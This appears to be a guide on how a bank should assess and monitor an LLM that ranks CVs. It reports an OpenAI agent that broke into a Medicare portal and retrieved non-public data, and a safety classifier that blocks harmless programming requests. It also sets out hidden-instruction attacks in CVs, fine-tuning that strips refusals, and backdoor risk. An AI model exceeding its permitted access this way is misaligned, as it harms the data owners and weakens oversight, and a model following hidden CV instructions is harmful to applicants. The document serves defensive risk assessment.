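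The bank could make this worse by adapting the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and to give the operator's instructions priority, and fine-tuning on old recruitment files changes the weights that store this training. If none of the files contains a hidden instruction, fine-tuning does not train the model to ignore one. Compression rounds the weights, which may be enough to make the model comply with a request that it only just refused before.

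Microsoft and Nvidia's warning about weakened protections covers both fine-tuning and compression. The *BadEngram* experiment supports the warning about fine-tuning, because retraining a tiny part of a model removed many of its refusals when a trigger was present. The researchers were trying to remove the refusals, so the result shows how small a change can be enough, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning does this by accident. They didn't test compression, so the bank has only the companies' warning about it.

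Fine-tuning can also strengthen a model. MetaSecAlign was trained for that purpose, but its 96% failure rate under adaptive attack is a reason not to assume that such training has worked. Either way, the bank has to measure the effect, and should do so on the final files, after all fine-tuning and compression.

| Change to candidate B | What the bank should rerun |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or merging with another model | Refusal tests; fixed and adaptive attacks on the bare model and the whole application; ordinary ranking quality |
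| Compression | Refusal tests and fixed attacks on the versions before and after; adaptive attacks on the whole application with the compressed version |
| New chat template or loading software | Fixed attacks on the whole application, then adaptive attacks if the rate has changed |

The refusal tests should reflect how the model will be used. A recruiter might ask the model to guess an applicant's religion or whether she is likely to become pregnant, and the bank needs to know whether the adapted model still declines. A model that passes all of these tests could still contain a backdoor.

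A small test can miss a loss of protection. If compression raised the attack success rate from 1% to 3%, the bank would expect one success in 100 attempts before the change and three after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The bank would need about 770 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

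## Deciding whether to deploy, and when to reassess

By now the bank has test results, contract terms, file hashes and several unanswered questions. Before deciding, it should classify each item as verified, claimed or unknown. In the table, "verified" means the bank has checked a fact itself. "Claimed" means it relies on the provider's word, even if a contract or an auditor's report supports the claim. "Unknown" means the bank has no usable answer.

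The results are invented. In the example, candidate A's provider accepted the clauses the bank asked for, and the bank tested the whole application with each model against 600 different hidden instructions, using a dummy mailbox.

| Question | Candidate A (hosted) | Candidate B (on the bank's servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model the bank assessed? | Claimed. The bank can compare answers but can't see the files | Verified. The hashes match the developer's |
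| How often does a hidden instruction lift an unqualified applicant into the top 20? | Verified: 3 of 600 attempts (0.5%) | Verified: 24 of 600 attempts (4%) |
| Can an instruction e-mail one applicant's details to another? | Verified for the attacks tried: 0 of 600 | Verified for the attacks tried: 0 of 600 |
| Does the model score otherwise identical CVs differently by sex or ethnic origin? | Verified: no clear difference in paired CVs | Verified: no clear difference in paired CVs |
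| Did anyone plant a backdoor or poison the training data? | Unknown | Unknown, though a detector found nothing |
| Who can read the CVs, and for how long? | Claimed, with an auditor's report on staff access | Verified. The CVs stay on the bank's servers |
| Will the model change without warning? | Claimed: 30 days' notice | Verified: only the bank can change its copy |
| Will the bank hear of new weaknesses? | Claimed: prompt notice | Unknown. The licence promises nothing |
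| Will the model be available next year? | Unknown | Verified for the present files, unknown for any successor |

The bank has verified more answers for candidate B, but that doesn't make candidate B safer, because one of those answers shows that it is eight times as easy to trick as candidate A.

### What the bank's own safeguards can cover

A compensating control is most useful when it limits the damage whatever the missing answer is. The bank will probably never learn whether either model contains a backdoor, and refusing every model with that gap would mean refusing them all. But if the model can only return a score, the worst a backdoor can do is make that score wrong.

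| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the model returns a score and has no tools | Misuse of the mailbox, by an applicant or a backdoor | Manipulated scores |
| A recruiter approves each invitation and reads each application before rejecting it | Most of the harm from a manipulated score | Recruiters who come to trust the score and read carelessly |
| One CV per request, without the applicant's name and address | Leaks from one applicant to another | A work history can identify someone by itself |
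| A filter that compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page | White or tiny text | Instructions in plain view, and honest applicants whom the filter flags |
| A log of every CV, score, model version and invitation | Nothing beforehand, but the bank can find the affected applicants afterwards | The harm already done |

Separating applicants' data takes the most redesign. In the original plan, the model reads many CVs together and ranks them, so an instruction in one CV can affect how the model treats the others. Instead, ordinary code can send the model each CV separately with the job description, then sort the scores. A hidden instruction can then change only its own applicant's score. This makes the ranking cruder, because the model never compares two applicants directly.

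Some gaps should stop deployment, because no safeguard would make up for them:

- **The provider forbids attack tests.** The bank would then have no result for its own application, and a good score in somebody else's doesn't carry over.
- **Nobody will say who can read stored CVs, or for how long.** The bank can't undo a leak, and removing names protects applicants only partly.
- **Candidate B's hash doesn't match the developer's.** A missing signature is an open risk that the bank can record and accept. A mismatch means that the bank has the wrong file.
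- **Paired CVs show that the model marks down a group of applicants.** A recruiter who reads one CV at a time would probably not notice the pattern.
- **Nobody at the bank has the authority to switch the system off.**

### A refusal and a conditional yes

The bank should refuse the original plan, with automatic invitations, for both models. The measured risk for candidate A looks small, but it covers only the attacks the bank tried. At a 0.5% success rate, the 50 hostile CVs assumed earlier would produce one undeserved invitation every four years. If a better trick spread among applicants and worked half the time, 100 copies of it would produce about 50 invitations before anyone noticed. Tier 3 also requires evidence from someone other than the provider, and the bank has none on poisoning.

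The benefit is too small to justify that. If the bank invites 2,000 people a year and a recruiter needs a minute to approve each invitation, automatic sending saves about 33 hours a year.

The bank can approve a reduced version with candidate A, in which the model scores one CV at a time and has no mailbox, and a recruiter reads every application before it can be rejected. This version belongs in tier 2. One piece of tier 2 evidence is missing because the bank can't prove which model the provider is running, so it adds a weekly test as a compensating control. Three successful manipulations in 600 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, which would mean roughly two manipulated scores every three years. Each would lead a recruiter to read an unqualified applicant's CV sooner than it deserved.

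Candidate B, at 4%, would produce about two manipulated scores a year. That is also tolerable with a recruiter reading every application, and a bank that couldn't let applicants' data leave its servers could reasonably choose B. The decision would also change if candidate A's provider withdrew permission to test, however good A's published scores were.

The approval should name the exact version, list the conditions and expire after twelve months. The bank should also review it before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to the system.

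Whoever runs the recruitment process, probably the head of human resources, should sign for the remaining risk, because that person benefits from the system and can do without it. A head of security who signed alone would be accepting a risk to applicants on another department's behalf, while someone who only uses the system would never have had to read about its weaknesses. The head of security should therefore write down what the tests found and what remains unknown, and the data protection officer should add written advice. If either objects, the decision should go to the bank's management body, which bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk under DORA. About a quarter of the organisations in Zeltser's survey had no single person or team accountable for AI security, so the bank should settle who is accountable before anyone needs to stop the system.

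The signed page should describe the risk concretely enough for the signatory to accept or reject it. For example, "a planted instruction will push an unqualified applicant up the list about once every four years, and perhaps as often as twice in three years" is more useful than "Residual risk: low", which gives the signatory very little information.

### How an approval goes out of date

An approval covers one model with one set of filters and tools. For hosted models, it can be hard to identify which model that is, because a provider may offer the same model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed version, or snapshot, while a general name, such as gpt-5-mini, refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently assigns to it. If the bank approves a general name, the provider can change the model behind it the next day without breaking any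 promise.

Even customers who use dated model names can be unsure what a shutdown notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running a dated snapshot in production had received a notice that it would shut down on 10 December 2026. The notice listed only dated names, and the customer couldn't tell whether the general name would keep working.

OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced retirement date. A deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API. OpenAI tells affected customers by e-mail and in its documentation. The independent guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives a minimum notice of three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for models labelled "preview", with less if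 safety or legal compliance requires it. The bank should therefore avoid preview models.

Actual notice can be longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that three image models would shut down on 1 December, about six months later. One was called chatgpt-image-latest, so even a model with "latest" in its name can be retired. The notice recommended replacing all three with gpt-image-2. OpenAI later changed its recommendation for at least one of them to two newer models, which its *Changelog* lists as released on 4 November. A customer who had already tested gpt-image-2 then had 27 days before the shutdown to decide whether to test again.

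Customers who fine-tuned a hosted model have a harder problem. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will no longer let even active customers start new fine-tuning jobs, although existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A bank that relied on one of these models couldn't repeat its fine-tuning on a successor.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, handles retirement differently. According to the tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o for retirement on 31 March 2026 and began upgrading them automatically on 9 March. Other types of deployment had until 1 October. A customer who ignored Microsoft's schedule might not notice the change, because the system would keep answering with a different model, whereas one who ignored OpenAI's e-mails would start getting errors.

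The automatic upgrade is probably better for an online shop's chat assistant. An error is safer for the CV system, because recruiters can read applications without scores for a few days, while an untested model could distort rankings for weeks. If the bank buys through Microsoft, it should check whether its type of deployment upgrades automatically and whether it can turn this off.

A bank that stays on an old model version to keep its approval valid may miss a large security improvement. On the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, the attack success rate fell by more than half from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, though it hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

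Filters can change while the model's name stays the same. After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier stopped a newly reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests in routine programming work, though Anthropic gave no figure.

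Suppose candidate A were Fable 5. A security specialist's CV, with words like "exploit" and "malware", might trigger the classifier. The older Opus 4.8 would then score that applicant, while Fable scored everyone else. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, but the bank could detect the switch only if its software recorded the notices.

### When to test again

Some of these changes arrive with a notice, and others the bank has to discover for itself.

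| Event | How the bank would find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider issues a new version or reassigns a general name | Notice, or an alarm in the weekly test | Repeat the full attack tests before switching |
| The provider announces a retirement | E-mail to the account holder | Choose a replacement at once and test it as a new model |
| Someone connects a new tool or widens a permission | The bank's own change records | Answer the four tier questions again, then run adaptive attacks |
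| The provider changes a filter | Perhaps only the weekly test | Repeat the fixed attacks and count the honest CVs it blocks |
| The bank changes its own instructions or filters | The bank's own change records | Repeat the fixed attacks |
| Someone publishes a new attack or weakness | Security news, researchers, the provider | Try it on the application within days |
| The provider or host has a security incident | Notice or press reports | Check logs, access keys and, for candidate B, hashes |
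| A department wants to use the system for something else, such as promotions | A request to the system's owner | Start a new assessment |
| Six months pass with none of these | Calendar | Run adaptive attacks with the best attacking model then available |

Responding quickly matters most when a weakness becomes public, because attackers read the announcement too. For this reason, Microsoft and Nvidia, quoted in Help Net Security, advise enterprises to "assess impact and mitigate risk promptly".

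For changes that nobody announces, the bank needs a regression test, a small fixed test that it repeats to see whether something that worked has stopped working. It could run this one every week:

| Part | What the bank runs | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 CVs from unqualified applicants, each with a different hidden instruction | 5 or more reach the top 20 |
| Ordinary ranking | 200 clean CVs, including 10 that recruiters would certainly invite | Fewer than 8 of the 10 reach the top 20 |
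| Equal treatment | 40 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent origin | A larger average gap than in any of ten runs at approval |
| Filters | The security specialists among the 200 clean CVs | A filter blocks one, or another model answers, when this did not happen at approval |

The first threshold comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes when attempts are independent. If the 200 attacks succeed at the 0.5% rate measured before approval, the bank should expect an average of one success per run. Five or more would occur by chance in about one run in 280, or roughly once in five years of weekly tests. If the true rate rose to 5%, a single run would reach the threshold about 97% of the time. If it rose to 2%, only 37% of runs would reach it, so the test detects large increases quickly but may take weeks to detect small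 ones.

The other thresholds are matters of judgement. Because the model's scores vary from run to run, the bank should run the test ten times before approval and adjust any threshold that would have triggered an alarm when nothing had changed.

Each run takes 480 requests and costs about $27 at the prices quoted earlier for Fable 5.2, with CVs of the same length. The test CVs must stay secret, or applicants could learn which tricks the bank checks for.

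After an alarm, the bank should repeat the test the same day. If the result is the same, recruiters should stop using the scores until the provider has explained the change and the bank has repeated its attack tests. The weekly test repeats old attacks, so a year without alarms doesn't show whether new ones would succeed.

### How news of a weakness reaches a customer

Many software companies run bug bounties, in which outsiders report flaws in return for money or recognition. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it announced a programme for the model on HackerOne, a platform for such reports. The programme invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks that unlock cybersecurity abilities. Someone who found that Fable followed instructions hidden in white text in a CV would probably have to report it through another channel. Bounty reports go to the provider, which then decides whether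 to tell customers.

For ordinary software, there are also public vulnerability databases, such as the CVE list, which give a reported flaw a number and record which versions of a product it affects. A company can compare the list with its inventory, find the affected copies and install the corrected version. This works well for the program that loads candidate B's files, so the bank should watch the list for flaws in that program.

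Flaws in the model itself are hard to record in a vulnerability database. A software flaw normally affects certain versions, and a patch removes it. A hidden instruction, by contrast, might work in 3% of attempts on one model and 8% on another, depending on the filters and the application around them. No version is free of the problem, so an entry could only record that the model is somewhat vulnerable, which is true of every model. Retraining might lower the rate without bringing it to zero, so nobody could mark the entry as fixed.

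There is also no agreed way to rate how serious such a flaw is, and the Fable 5 case shows how this can hurt customers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It regarded the finding as minor, while the government considered it serious enough to restrict the models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it published the list of models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

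Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task the method works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the method. A trick that lifts CVs to the top of a list would score high on the last two if it circulated on social media, but very low on the first two, because a better rank gives an applicant no dangerous ability. The scale is meant for misuse, so the bank could receive a "low severity" notice about a weakness that ruins its rankings.

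A provider may also tell others about a weakness before it tells its customers. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promises to notify the "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. It makes no similar promise to business customers. Providers also have legal duties to report serious incidents to public authorities, so a regulator could know of a weakness in candidate A for weeks while the bank kept using the model. A customer's best protection is still the contract clause on notice.

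### How long notice took in the Medicare case

A breach in Australia shows how slow a provider can be to inform even a national government. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

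| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

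At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's own record of the incident and its first message to the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the delay. In mitigation, OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its staff may have needed time to work out what had happened. It also found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence.

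Services Australia was affected but had no contract entitling it to a warning about this agent, so the case doesn't show how fast OpenAI would tell a paying customer. A customer whose contract requires notice within 72 hours is in a much stronger position. But the 72 hours usually start when the provider discovers the incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover this one. With the same delays, a bank with such a contract would have heard in mid-August about an incident in June.

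The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff opened it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and several security bodies didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the e-mail. The bank should give each provider an e-mail address for security warnings that someone checks at weekends, put it in the contract, and ask for a test message once a year. The bank should take the same care with retirement notices, which may otherwise go to an engineer who opened the account and has since left.

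### When the model disappears

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5.21 pm US Eastern time (11.21 pm in most of the EU), Anthropic received an order to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Many European customers would have discovered this on Monday morning.

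The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft came back later. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026), puts the interruption at nineteen days, which matches Anthropic's dates. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement between the company and the administration "a fragile truce". De Mooy points out that banks and other customers had learned without warning that a government could cut off a critical supplier, with no published criteria and no set process for restoring access.

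The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a customer could have moved to Opus 4.8 the same evening. A different order could cover all of a company's models, or several American companies at once. European customers are more exposed than American ones, because an export control can exclude them while service in the United States continues.

A bank that has downloaded a model's open weights can keep using that copy, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. DeepSeek, known for models that anyone can download, published conditions for future releases on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, with separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of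 control.

- A model less capable than the strongest open-weight model can go out.
- One that matches or exceeds that model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval first.
- One that reaches the worldwide frontier stays off the download sites unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient safety margin below its own red lines.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for use through DeepSeek's website or API doesn't extend to downloads. DeepSeek hasn't closed any existing model, and it says it remains committed to open weights. The policy may never affect a model as modest as one that scores CVs. But if candidate B came from DeepSeek, its successor might be available only on DeepSeek's servers, and the bank would have to send its applicants' data there, change developers or stay with an ageing model. The bank could still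 turn to other developers. TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had released its new Qwen4-35B-A3B as an open model.

Under the policy, DeepSeek will test models intended for download without its own service's filters, which is how the bank would receive them. If DeepSeek published those results, they would be more relevant to candidate B than tests through an API, although prompt injection isn't one of the four risk areas.

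The CV system's first fallback is already in place, because the conditional approval requires a recruiter to read every application before rejecting it. If candidate A became unavailable for nineteen days, about 2,600 applications would arrive without a score, and recruiters would read them in order of arrival. The bank would lose the convenience of seeing the most promising ones first. The original plan had no such fallback, since recruiters would have stopped reading most applications and the bank might no longer have had enough staff to start again.

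For a vacancy with 2,000 applicants, the bank might want scores during an outage as well, and candidate B could provide them. It runs on the bank's own machines, comes from a different company and has already been through the same tests. The bank would prepare it as follows:

1. Store the approved files, the loading software and their hashes, and reserve the hardware to run them.
2. Keep the bank's filters and logs outside the model's own software, so that they work with either model.
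3. Run the weekly test on candidate B once a month, with its own alarm threshold. Its expected result is 8 successes in 200, so a limit of 5 would raise constant alarms.
4. Twice a year, switch one closed vacancy to candidate B without warning the team, and time how long it takes to produce a usable list.
5. Write down who can order the switch, and who can do it at 11 pm on a Friday.

During a real switch, the bank should rescore every applicant for a vacancy with candidate B. The two models score differently, and an 80 from one may be equivalent to a 70 from the other, so a mixed list would favour people according to the day they applied. Over nineteen days, the bank would expect two or three hostile CVs, and at a 4% success rate there is about a 10% chance that one of them would work. The signatory should accept that higher success rate before any outage. When candidate A returns, the bank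 should test it again before recruiters use its scores, since Fable 5 came back with different filters.
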